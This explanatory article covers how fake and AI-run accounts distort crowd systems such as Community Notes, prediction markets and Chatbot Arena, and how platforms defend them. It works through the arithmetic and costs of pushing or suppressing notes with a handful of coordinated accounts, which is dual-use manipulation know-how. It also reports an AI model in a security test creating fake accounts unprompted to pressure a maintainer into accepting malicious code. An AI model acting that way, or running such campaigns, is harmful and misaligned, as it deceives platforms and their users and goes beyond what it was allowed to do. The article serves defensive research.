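# Protecting crowd forecasting and rating systems from AI-generated participants

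## How crowd systems work and how fake participants distort them

A crowd system combines many participants' votes, ratings, forecasts or trades into one published result. Some, such as Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, produce forecasts. Metaculus participants estimate how likely an event is, and the platform publishes a combined probability. Polymarket participants trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Other crowd systems check facts. Participants in Community Notes, on the social network X, write short notes that add context to posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note under the post once its ratings satisfy a formula. Still others, such as Chatbot Arena, collect preferences. Visitors see two answers from unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to rank the models. AI companies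 also pay people to make such comparisons, and train models on the resulting preference data, or records of which answer people preferred.

A system's aggregation rule is the formula that turns individual inputs into the published result. It may be a plain average or something far more complex, but it only works if there are many separate participants. Suppose each participant's estimate misses the truth by an error with variance σ², and the errors are independent. The average of n estimates then has variance σ²/n, so a hundred participants cut the typical error to a tenth. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance becomes σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, which never falls below ρσ² however many people join. At a correlation of 0.2, the average of a hundred participants is only about as accurate as that of five independent ones. This is why *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder,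 Cha and colleagues, 2026) treats independence as the condition that the "wisdom of crowds" depends on. An operator who controls many accounts does more damage than a correlated crowd, because the operator also chooses the direction of the error.

### Why separate accounts are hard to prove

In a Sybil attack, one operator controls many accounts that the system counts as separate participants. The term comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about peer-to-peer networks. In these networks, strangers' computers store files for one another and keep several copies in case a host is faulty or hostile. These copies give no protection if one machine is posing as all the hosts. Douceur distinguishes an entity (the actual machine or person) from an identity (the name it presents), and asks how a participant can tell that two identities belong to different entities.

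A trusted agency could vouch for newcomers. Without one, a participant can test them directly by setting a task that one entity could not do alone, such as solving several computational puzzles within a time limit. Douceur proves that an entity with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can still pass as ρ participants. He also proves that unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, one entity can pass as any number of participants, because it can solve one puzzle, free the machine, and solve the next under a new name.

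Vouching by existing members works no better. If the system admits anyone whom q members vouch for, an operator with q identities inside can vouch for as many more as they like. If honest members don't coordinate when they check newcomers, even an operator with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, the operator can get 100 identities admitted.

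A system can rule out the attack only if all entities have nearly identical resources, every identity is tested simultaneously across the whole system, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants. Douceur concludes that in a large system these conditions are "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements".

Most crowd systems have a central authority, the company that runs them, but this helps only if the company knows which accounts belong to which people. It usually doesn't, so it relies on other organisations' records, most often those of the mobile operators that issue phone numbers. Douceur calls this implicit certification and warns that an unrelated change in the outside mechanism can undo the protection. His example is a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended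 on a central body continuing to ration addresses. Phone numbers have the same weakness. Platforms also admit accounts one at a time over months and years, and this sequential testing sets no limit on how many accounts one person can create.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* lists trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely. It adds that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the certifying authority issues one identity per entity. In practice, somebody has to check this by hand or in person, then find and cancel lost or stolen identities afterwards.

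### Fake accounts and three things people confuse with them

An account is fake if its operator already has another one, whether a person or software runs it. Someone who types by hand into forty accounts therefore has thirty-nine fake ones, and a person's only account is not fake even if a program posts from it. A rule of one account per person would stop fake accounts to the extent that the system could enforce it. Enforcement is imperfect because attackers can hijack verified accounts, as Schroeder and colleagues point out.

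A paid rater who pastes every question into a chatbot is a real person with one account, so identity checks and a limit of one account per person do not stop this. If a thousand raters consult the same model, their answers are no longer independent and amount to something much closer to one opinion than to a thousand.

Declared AI participants are accounts openly identified as AI and admitted under the system's rules. A one-person-one-account rule, read literally, would exclude them along with the fake accounts, so a system that allows them needs separate limits on how many each operator may register and how much their inputs count.

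Brigades are groups of real people who coordinate their votes. Each member has one account and is who they claim to be, so they are all allowed in under the rule. It can also be hard to tell whether a brigade is abusive, because genuine grassroots campaigns arrive in bursts too. Schroeder and colleagues concede that these campaigns are difficult to distinguish from malicious AI coordination.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) measures what happens when AI answers multiply without new evidence behind them. Declared AI participants and people who let an AI answer for them both pose this risk. Bara defines an "epistemic Sybil" as a report Z that adds no information about the true state Θ beyond what the already collected reports R contain, or I(Θ; Z | R) = 0. The definition doesn't depend on who wrote the report or how it reads. In the experiment, which took more than 20,000 calls to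 a language model, AI agents reported on invented documents, and a simple formula combined their reports as if each were independent. With one report from one source, the formula's stated range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports from that same source, the figure fell to 26.3% because the range had become far too narrow. When Bara held the number of reports fixed and raised the number of separate sources to 16, the problem went away.

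Filtering out similar answers did not help much when Bara tested a method that groups reports by resemblance and counts the groups. Changing how the reports presented the evidence shifted the count by about 1.4 groups, while a fourfold change in the number of true sources shifted it by 0.04. A crowd system that looks for copied phrasing may therefore miss answers that share a source, and may also penalize honest participants who happen to agree.

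### What an attack costs

An attack pays when the changed result is worth more to the operator than the attack costs:

V > F + (n × a) + (m × c)

V is the value of the changed result, and F is the fixed cost, such as writing software and learning how the system works. The operator needs n accounts, which cost a each, and performs m actions (votes, ratings, comments), which cost c each.

The aggregation rule largely determines n. If a product has 100 honest ratings averaging 3.0 stars and the site publishes the plain average, adding k false five-star ratings changes the average to (300 + 5k)/(100 + k). This reaches 4.0 when k = 100, so the operator needs as many false ratings as there are honest ones. Reaching 4.5 would take 300. In general, lifting the average of N ratings from s to t takes N(t − s)/(5 − t) false five-star ratings. A product with 10,000 honest ratings would need 10,000 false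 ones to go from 3.0 to 4.0, so a large honest crowd is itself a defence, and obscure forecasting questions and new products with only a handful of ratings are easy targets.

The lowest tier of account requires only a phone number that can receive a code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of these verifications on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) summarises a year of its data, to July 2025. Verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because of SIM card costs and photo ID rules, but nearly as cheap in Britain and the United States as in Russia. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. An operator who had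 to pay for failures would therefore pay the first vendor almost five times the listed price for each successful verification.

*Inside the Account Fraud Economy*, from RH-ISAC, a body through which retailers and hotels share information about threats, counts 13.2 million sales of accounts tagged "verified", "KYC" (know your customer, meaning an identity check) or "2FA" (a second login step) in the first quarter of 2026. The sales totaled $24.6 million, or about $1.86 per account. The data come from Kasada, a company that sells protection against bots, and include accounts stolen from real customers, so the average is only a rough guide to the price of a fresh account on a crowd system. SC Media reports on a study of 25 underground markets by AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering group, which covers accounts that have to pass a document check.

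| What the operator buys | Price each | Cost of 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification, UK | $0.10 | $10 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification, US | $0.26 | $26 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification, Japan | $4.93 | $493 | University of Cambridge |
| Account tagged verified, KYC or 2FA | about $1.86 | about $186 | RH-ISAC |
| ID scan with matching selfie | from $30 | from $3,000 | SC Media |
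| Invented identity with a credit history | about $200 | about $20,000 | RH-ISAC |
| Cryptocurrency account that has passed an ID check | $200–400 | $20,000–40,000 | SC Media |

Based on these figures, the accounts needed to add the extra star cost $26 on an American site that requires a phone number, and probably thousands of dollars on one that requires documents.

Multiplying a price by the number of accounts can still overstate an operator's total cost, because one purchase may serve several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) illustrates this with older published prices for Google accounts. A single-use code cost 14 cents and a SIM card between 14 and 42 cents, but 58% of abusive accounts shared a phone number with at least four others. The most expensive card costs less than separate codes for four or more accounts, and with five accounts per card it costs about 8 cents an account.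 The prices are out of date, but a platform still has to limit how many accounts share a phone number, as well as require one. Even then, the operator can spread the cost over other sites. According to a researcher on the Cambridge index, one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms.

### What AI changes

AI lowers the cost per action, makes each account more believable, and reduces the skill an operator needs to coordinate many accounts at once, but it does not make phone numbers cheaper. The saving is small for star ratings, since simple scripts have long been able to click buttons. It is much larger for actions that take thought, such as arguing a point, explaining a forecast or comparing two long answers, because operators used to have to pay people to do them.

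The best-known field test took place on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) describes how a University of Zurich team posted AI-written replies there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. Some of the accounts posed as rape survivors, or as Black people who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* (2025), a second AI used the posting history of the people being answered to guess their age, race, gender, location and politics. VICE's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* (2025) reports that the team posted more than 1,700 comments. It also reports that a draft of the study found them three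 to six times as persuasive as human comments, measured by the "deltas" that users award to comments that change their minds.

That multiple comes from a draft and should be treated with some caution. There is stronger evidence that the experiment stayed hidden, since the forum has strict rules and active moderators, yet its members and Reddit learned of the experiment only after it ended. The accounts wrote comments but did not try to swing a vote count, and researchers reviewed the text before posting it, so the experiment is better evidence of how believable such accounts can be than of how cheaply an operator could run them without staff. Few similar experiments are likely to follow. The moderators called this one unauthorised, and the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts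 on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. Reddit's chief executive said in response that the company would explore outside services that "verify humanity", according to Biometric Update's *Proof of personhood protocols jockey to establish networks of ‘verified humans’* (2025).

Schroeder and colleagues, writing in *Science* in January 2026, describe a fully automated version, which they call a "malicious AI swarm". It is a set of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of such personas. The usual method for catching coordinated accounts looks for activity too similar to be coincidence, so it is less likely to catch agents that vary their slang, posting times and arguments. Part of this already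 exists: the University of Cambridge page mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. In a July 2026 security test with open internet access and some safety filters off, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created fake accounts, without instructions to do so, to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute described the incident that October (AISI 2026), and its *Incident Report* states that the maintainer refused.

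The article in *Science* presents the harms to democracy as conditional and gives a reason to doubt them. During the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Volume alone may therefore persuade very few people. This is less reassuring for crowd systems than for social networks, because an aggregation rule counts a fake account's vote even if nobody reads it or is persuaded by it.

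### The families of defence

Schroeder and colleagues expect detection and evasion methods to keep adapting to each other, so they want defences that make attacks harder to carry out and more likely to be discovered, without promising to prevent them all. Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a human who holds no other account on that service. It makes each account harder to obtain, and a personhood credential can provide it without revealing who the holder is. Reputation weighting gives more influence to accounts with better records, so a new account has little influence until its operator has spent time building a record. A stake is money or tokens that a participant loses if judged wrong, which makes every false action risky. Population sampling checks the published result against ratings from participants whom the system chose, so an operator gains little by volunteering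 extra accounts. A trust graph is a network of links between accounts that limits how much influence unknown accounts can gain. An operator must therefore win links from established participants before a large number of new accounts becomes useful.

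## Community Notes: how coordinated raters can imitate agreement between opposing sides

Enough favourable votes can raise a plain average, so Community Notes instead uses a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. A thousand extra votes from one political camp may not move a note at all. But the algorithm infers who usually disagrees from accounts' past votes, and an operator can give an account almost any voting history. A few accounts that have always voted like one side can then make a note appear to have that side's support when the real people on that side haven't supported it.

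### How the algorithm scores a note

Raters mark each note "Helpful" (1), "Somewhat Helpful" (0.5) or "Not Helpful" (0). People do this rating, although X has let declared AI participants write notes since 2025, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. X's software then fits one formula to all the ratings at once:

predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

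- The global mean is the general level of all ratings.
- The rater intercept is how generous or harsh one rater is compared with the rest.
- The rater factor is that rater's position on a scale of viewpoints.
- The note factor is how strongly the note appeals to one end of the scale. If it has the same sign as the rater factor, the product is positive and the formula predicts a better rating.
- The note intercept is the approval left over after the other terms have accounted for generosity and shared viewpoint.

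X shows a note publicly if its intercept passes about 0.40. The software adjusts all the numbers together to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings as small as possible. Raters who keep disagreeing about the same notes end up at opposite ends of the scale, which in practice mostly follows political orientation, even though nobody enters the raters' politics. The software also applies a penalty on large values, called regularisation, which keeps the values for raters and notes with few ratings close to zero.

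### One note worked through

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the calculation for a single note as fitting a straight line to a set of points, one for each rater. The horizontal axis shows the rater's position, which is treated as known, and the vertical axis shows the rating minus a baseline (the global mean plus that rater's intercept). The slope of the best-fitting line is the note factor, and its height at position zero is the note intercept. In the example below, the baseline is 0.2 for every rater and there is no regularisation.

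Ten raters at +0.5 vote "Helpful", so their points are at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Ten raters at −0.5 vote "Not Helpful", so their points are at −0.2. The line passes through 0.3 at position zero, halfway between the two groups, and the note stays hidden.

An operator now adds three "Helpful" votes from accounts at −0.5. The average rating in that group of thirteen becomes 3/13, or 0.23, which is 0.03 after subtracting the baseline. The halfway point rises to (0.8 + 0.03)/2 = 0.415, just above the threshold, even though all ten real raters at −0.5 still reject the note.

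| "Helpful" votes added | Position of those accounts | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.30 |
| 100 | +0.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.42 |

The hundred votes at +0.5 change nothing because they fall on a point the line already passes through, although they would have raised a plain average from 50% to 92%. Accounts at zero are about half as useful as accounts at −0.5, and the operator would need six of them. New accounts start at zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that regularisation keeps a new account near zero until enough ratings accumulate, so the formula treats it as a neutral rater.

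*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second test in X's code, which requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The note in the example would fail this test because the slope of its line is still 0.77 after the three false votes. The operator would need eleven false votes to bring it low enough. Selvam and colleagues count only the votes needed to pass the intercept threshold, so their figures may be too low for notes that divide raters this sharply.

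### How many real notes a few accounts could move

Selvam and colleagues measured how well this would work on notes from the live system, but only in simulation, using the code and data that X publishes. Selvam, a Stanford researcher, had interned on X's Community Notes team, and four co-authors work on Community Notes at the AI company xAI. They therefore knew the system well and could change it, but they also have an interest in how secure it looks.

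The data contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, up to January 2025. The team first checked whether accounts could take up chosen positions on the scale. X releases ratings after a 48-hour delay, so an operator has to predict the factor of a new note. The team trained a small model to do this from the note's text alone. Each of 100 simulated accounts then rated 100 randomly chosen notes as a person at its target position would. When the team added these ratings to the data and ran X's formula, the accounts' positions were spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

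They then calculated how many ratings it would take to push each hidden note over the threshold. They used notes less than two weeks old, because X locks a note's status after that. For each note, they added the most effective rating, recalculated the intercept, and repeated this one rating at a time until the intercept passed 0.40. They did this first for accounts limited to the range the simulation had reached, then for accounts anywhere between −1 and 1, the range real raters occupy.

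| Notes with an intercept below | Movable with under 10 ratings, positions −0.4 to 0.4 | Movable with under 10 ratings, positions −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "Not Helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all hidden notes) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

An operator could push 10.7% of the notes in the lower half over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings, or 7.0% using the positions that the simulated accounts actually reached. It could not do this with notes that raters had clearly rejected. The figure in the last row is much higher because it includes notes already close to the threshold, many of which may be good notes with too few ratings. Precise positioning mattered little. When the team moved each account up to 0.15 away from its ideal position, 99% of notes needed at most one extra rating.

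These figures describe only the core formula of Community Notes. Selvam and colleagues left out X's other safeguards and assumed that only the attacker adds ratings. In reality, a note that becomes visible attracts more raters, who may vote it down again. Other simplifications may make an attack look harder than it is. Adding the best rating one at a time may not find the smallest possible set of ratings, and an attacker could give the accounts a history of harsh ratings, which would make their rare "Helpful" votes count for more.

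### When a "Not Helpful" vote raises the score

Because the intercept comes from a fitted line, a "Not Helpful" vote can raise it and a "Helpful" vote can lower it. Suppose a note has ten raters, all on one side of the scale, five at −0.4 and five at −0.6, and all vote "Somewhat Helpful". With the same baseline of 0.2, every point is at 0.3, so the line is flat and the intercept is 0.3. If an eleventh rater, at −1, votes "Not Helpful", the left end of the line tips down and the right end swings up, which raises the intercept to 0.63. If that rater votes "Helpful" instead, the line tips the other way and the intercept falls to about −0.03.

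This happens because nobody near zero has rated the note, so the formula has to extend the line from voters on one side. An extreme rater's dislike then looks like evidence that the note appeals to the other side. Selvam and colleagues derive the exact condition. If the existing raters' positions have mean m and variance s², a "Not Helpful" vote from position x is the better choice for raising the intercept when

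s² < m(x − m) − (1 + 1/N)λ

where N is the number of existing ratings and λ is the penalty on the note factor. With m at −0.5 and x at −1, the variance must be below roughly 0.25. The new rater therefore has to be more extreme than a tightly clustered group on the same side. The authors call such cases rare and the property undesirable. It does complicate detection, since a search for suspicious "Helpful" votes would miss this one.

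### What the attack costs

Selvam and colleagues price the manipulation of one note at $30.50. They add the cost of training the prediction model, the cost of the accounts and the cost of the votes:

$0 + (10 ratings × 1 account per rating × $3) + (10 ratings × $0.05) = $30.50

The model costs almost nothing because the training data are public and the computation fits within a commercial service's free tier. The $3 covers a month of the cheapest American prepaid phone plan, since Community Notes requires a phone number from a trusted carrier. The five cents covers ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage.

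That is a low estimate for an operator who starts from nothing. Raters' accounts must be at least six months old, and ten phone plans for six months cost $180. The estimate also covers only the final ten votes. If each account first casts 100 votes to establish its position, as in the simulation, that adds 1,000 votes, or $50 at the same rate, for a total of about $230. Automating the votes would save most of the $50 but nothing on the phone plans, and no Community Notes product offers a public interface for submitting ratings. An operator could spread the cost of the accounts over many notes, but accounts that repeatedly vote together are easier to spot.

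Either sum is small compared with what a campaign might pay to attach a misleading note to a rival's post in the last days of an election. The price of accounts is therefore a weak defence on its own, and much depends on how many accounts the rest of the system requires an operator to use.

### Hiding notes instead of promoting them

An operator may prefer to remove a correction rather than publish a false one. The same calculation applies to removing notes, and Selvam and colleagues find that a handful of hostile votes could push many visible notes below the threshold. X makes this slightly harder, because in some cases a note that has reached 0.40 must fall below 0.39 before it disappears.

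Truong and colleagues, at Indiana University, studied suppression across the whole system. Nobody knows the true quality of real notes, so they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with known qualities and leanings, matching the number and mix of ratings to X's data. They then ran X's open-source code on the simulated ratings and could count how many good notes it failed to publish.

They then made some raters hostile. These raters voted honestly on poor notes but marked down notes that deserved publication. When hostile raters marked down every good note they saw, without coordinating, every published note was unhelpful once they made up about 12% of all raters. When they marked down only good notes that leaned one way, some of those notes were suppressed once about 5% of raters were hostile, and almost all were at about 20%. Notes leaning the other way were unaffected. The share of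 hostile raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, and was lowest when the honest raters were polarised and chose notes according to their own leanings.

X's code has a filter that should catch hostile raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This works while hostile raters are scarce, but at around 12% they begin to change the outcomes themselves. Their ratings then match the outcomes, and the filter leaves them in.

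The simulation by Truong and colleagues is better evidence for how the filter fails than for how many accounts a particular attack needs. It scattered the hostile raters across notes at random, whereas raters on X choose what to rate, so the 5% figure should not be used to estimate the cost of hiding one note. Goyal and colleagues count about 412,000 people who each made more than ten ratings in the six months before the 2024 US election. Five per cent of them would be about 20,600 accounts, and their phone plans alone would cost about $62,000 a month. But five accounts, a negligible share of all raters, would be an eighth of the raters on a note with forty ratings. The simulation also gives every rater a single fixed leaning, and its raters follow simple rules that real people may not.

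In the results, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to about 1% as hostile raters increased. X could watch for a sudden drop like this on one side of an argument as a possible warning sign, but it would need an independent way to label which side each note favours, because the attack also makes the algorithm's own estimates of leaning less accurate.

### What people have done so far

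The clearest known campaign took place during the 2024 UK general election. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identifies five accounts that worked together to remove notes from 84 posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and other Conservative accounts. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote notes arguing that no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were rarely active outside the election. An unusually high share of the targeted notes lost their "Helpful" status.

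Indicator calls this possibly the first documented case of systematic manipulation of Community Notes for political ends. It describes a group of users, not AI agents, but could not establish who ran the operation. The five accounts could have been a brigade of five people or a small Sybil attack by one person. Indicator also says that some of the group's objections were correct and that some of the notes survived. Notes on divisive posts can lose their status without any campaign, so the evidence that the accounts coordinated is stronger than the evidence for how much of the loss they caused.

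Larger groups have organised publicly. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "Not Helpful". The note had become visible about three hours after its author proposed it, and it stopped being visible about a day later. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, found at least twenty more such appeals, also addressed to real people, from that channel and one other.

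Researchers and journalists do not appear to have documented an AI-run campaign to rate notes as of December 2026. The nearest case is a network of 200,000 accounts that X said in August it had found. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, about 200 of them posted text and images against AI data centres, and some of the images were apparently made with ChatGPT. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026) lists the network as an AI incident because of those posts. Neither source mentions note ratings. This is only mildly reassuring, because copied text and almost uniform votes exposed the British accounts, while accounts built the way Selvam and colleagues describe would have varied histories and might never write a note.

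### X's safeguards and what they cost

Any safeguard that holds notes back lengthens an already long delay. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average of 26 hours, by which time most people who would see the post had already seen it. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no visible note on 93.1% of the false posts about the US midterms that it examined. Strict safeguards are only one possible reason for missing notes, since notes also go unpublished when too few people rate them.

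Correlated-rater detection looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes. X can discard their ratings, or recalculate a note's score without them and see how much it changes. This safeguard is the best suited to the attack by Selvam and colleagues, because an operator who reuses the same accounts leaves a clearer pattern each time. To avoid detection, the operator has to rotate accounts and therefore needs more of them. However, honest people who follow the same subject also rate the same notes, and if X discards their ratings, a good note has to wait for ratings from other people.

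X also recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that scores too low without them must gather more ratings. This limits the influence of accounts that an operator uses on many notes, but the most active raters also supply many of the honest ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) shows that activity has become concentrated in a shrinking core of contributors. In simulations, removing a very small number of them caused some notes to appear and others to disappear. The check can therefore delay a sound note because its first raters were highly active.

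Another rule requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the scale, and sometimes more. In the worked example, the operator had three votes at −0.5 and would need a fourth. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does little else to stop an operator who already has accounts on both sides. It does more harm on subjects that interest only one side, where an accurate note may take a long time to get its fourth "Helpful" rating from the other.

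#### Population sampling

The attack works because accounts can choose which notes to rate. To counter this, X introduced a form of population sampling as part of work by Selvam and colleagues. Anyone can still rate any note, but X also asks contributors for ratings through notifications and a "Needs Your Help" feed. It then recalculates the note's score using only the requested ratings, and does not show the note if this score differs too much from the original.

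If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an operator would need about 100 accounts for every one that received a request. Ten requested ratings would take 1,000 accounts, raising the phone bill from $30 to $3,000. This hundredfold increase comes from the paper's cost model, not from observed attacks. The increase would be smaller for later notes, because the operator could reuse the accounts.

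Selvam and colleagues argue that this defence, unlike the others, neither shuts people out nor slows notes down. Whether that holds depends on how many people answer. With twenty requested ratings and opinion evenly split, chance alone can move the average by about 0.11 (one standard error), roughly as much as the three false votes moved the note in the example. X must either tolerate differences of that size, and let some manipulation through, or wait for more answers. Software can also answer every request while people ignore many, so fake accounts could make up a larger share of the responses than of all contributors. Even so, sampling addresses the underlying weakness by making an operator's influence depend on their share of all contributors instead of their share of the few who turn up to rate one note.

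#### Changes with a higher price

Selvam and colleagues consider several other ways to make the attack dearer:

- A higher threshold, or a larger minimum number of ratings, would require more false votes but also delay or hide good notes.
- Stricter checks on phone numbers or older accounts would make each account more expensive and exclude some legitimate contributors.
- CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to block automated visitors, would slow down honest raters as well.
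- Extra dimensions on the scale of viewpoints would make opponents harder to imitate, but the formula might then reward agreement between people who differ in their taste for humour or writing style.

X could also stop publishing its code and ratings, which would make a note's factor harder to predict. But both research teams used that data to find these weaknesses. Truong and colleagues chose to study X because Meta and TikTok, which run similar programmes, don't give researchers access to their data or algorithms.

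#### Giving reliable raters more weight

Reputation weighting might improve both speed and security. After adjusting for viewpoint, X's formula gives every rater equal influence over a note's intercept. Goyal and colleagues propose multiplying the note intercept in the formula by a weight for each rater. The weight is high if the rater's past votes, adjusted for generosity and viewpoint, tracked the scores that notes eventually received. It is low for people who vote at random, always vote the same way or vote purely according to viewpoint.

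They tested this on 45 million ratings from May to October 2024. The weighted formula needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy, judged against each model's own later scores. They also simulated 100 groups that each gave "Not Helpful" votes to well-regarded notes from the opposing side. Weighting reduced the squared movement in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, depending on group size. It helped least against the smallest groups, which had ten raters each and were closest in size to the British one.

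An operator can also earn a good reputation by voting honestly on many notes and then abuse it on a few, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. The accounts in the simulation by Selvam and colleagues would probably do this without extra effort, because they vote according to each note's predicted quality as well as its leaning. Under the proposal, new accounts start with full weight. Starting them at zero would force an operator to build a record before gaining any influence, but honest newcomers would have to do the same, and notes would take longer to get enough ratings that count.

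## Community Notes: AI accounts that write notes openly while people rate them

In September 2025, X admitted the first declared AI participants to Community Notes as note writers, through a separate route and with a visible label, but kept rating for people. This arrangement relies on notes having no effect until people rate them. An operator who registers fifty AI writers can put more notes in front of raters but can't vote on which ones appear, as fake raters could.

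Li, De and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning a few months earlier in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X. They argue that people trust a note because of who approved it, regardless of who drafted it. Language models can quickly search, compare sources and write a neutral summary, so they can cover far more posts than volunteers. People are better at handling breaking news and niche subjects and at judging how readers will take a post. The authors would therefore put notes from people and models in one pool, have the same human raters choose among them, and train models on the ratings. Because this system relies on the raters, they also want stronger checks that each rating account belongs to a different real person.

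### How an AI writer gets in

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the entry rules on behalf of X's own team. A developer needs an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and is not already a Community Notes contributor. The account writes test notes, and software checks the latest 50:

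- At least 95% must have working links.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A model predicts whether raters would find each note relevant and free of opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of past published notes, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these checks establishes whether a note is true. Once an account is admitted, X bases its daily quota on the share of its recent notes that raters accepted minus the share they rejected. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Human writers average about 1.4%, which would earn an AI account roughly five notes a day. By the time of the paper, 65 accounts had started the entry test, 32 had gone on to submit notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

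Purple text marks a note as AI-written but doesn't show raters how the AI wrote it. Columbia Journalism Review points out that X can't see how a developer's bot works either.

### Why AI notes appear twice as often

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, studied the first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. It found 24 active AI accounts, which wrote 7.4% of all notes. To appear, a note has to reach a verdict of "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and that verdict has to be "Helpful". The table shows these two steps separately.

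| | AI writers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Share that reached a verdict | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| Share of verdicts that were "Helpful" | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Share of all notes shown | 18.0% | 8.9% |

The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it. It counts every undecided note as a failure, even if hardly anyone rated it, while the 88.8% figure excludes undecided notes. AI notes were about 1.6 times as likely as human notes to reach a verdict and, among notes that reached one, 1.3 times as likely to succeed. Most of their advantage therefore comes from reaching a verdict, which depends partly on how many people see the post.

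X helps AI writers choose posts by giving them feeds of posts that users have already questioned, whereas people write about whatever they come across. AI accounts can only flag a post as misleading, while 17.6% of human notes argued that a post was not misleading. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) excludes such notes from part of its analysis because X doesn't publish them. These notes explain only a little of the gap, because even if none of them counted as shown, removing them would raise the human rate from 8.9% to about 11%.

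Deleting weak notes can also inflate the 88.8% figure. In June 2026, X's own AI writer checked its notes' ratings every minute and deleted notes that were unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. If operators did this during R Street's study, they removed some of their worst notes before raters reached a verdict.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) removed much of this selection by comparing 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, the reverse of R Street's result. The AI writer couldn't write a note until enough users had flagged the post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and AI notes received 22.

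Regularisation therefore held the AI notes' scores down more. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, writes the effect as

note score = r × k/(k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r is the average approval left after adjusting for raters' generosity and viewpoints. It is as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. To reach the threshold of 0.40, a note with 51 ratings needs an r of 0.47, while a note with 22 needs 0.56.

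Li and Bakker then recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. When the same person rated one of each, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the rest. The AI notes still had a modest advantage, which suggests that selection explains much of the gap R Street found. However, Li and Bakker tested only one AI writer, and others may be better.

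### Who runs the accounts

R Street's averages don't show that two accounts performed poorly. One wrote 101 notes and succeeded in 31.6% of its verdicts, and the other wrote 217 and succeeded in 46.2%. R Street wants X to suspend accounts that keep doing badly. The quota that Miller and colleagues describe reduces such an account's output, but never below two notes a day.

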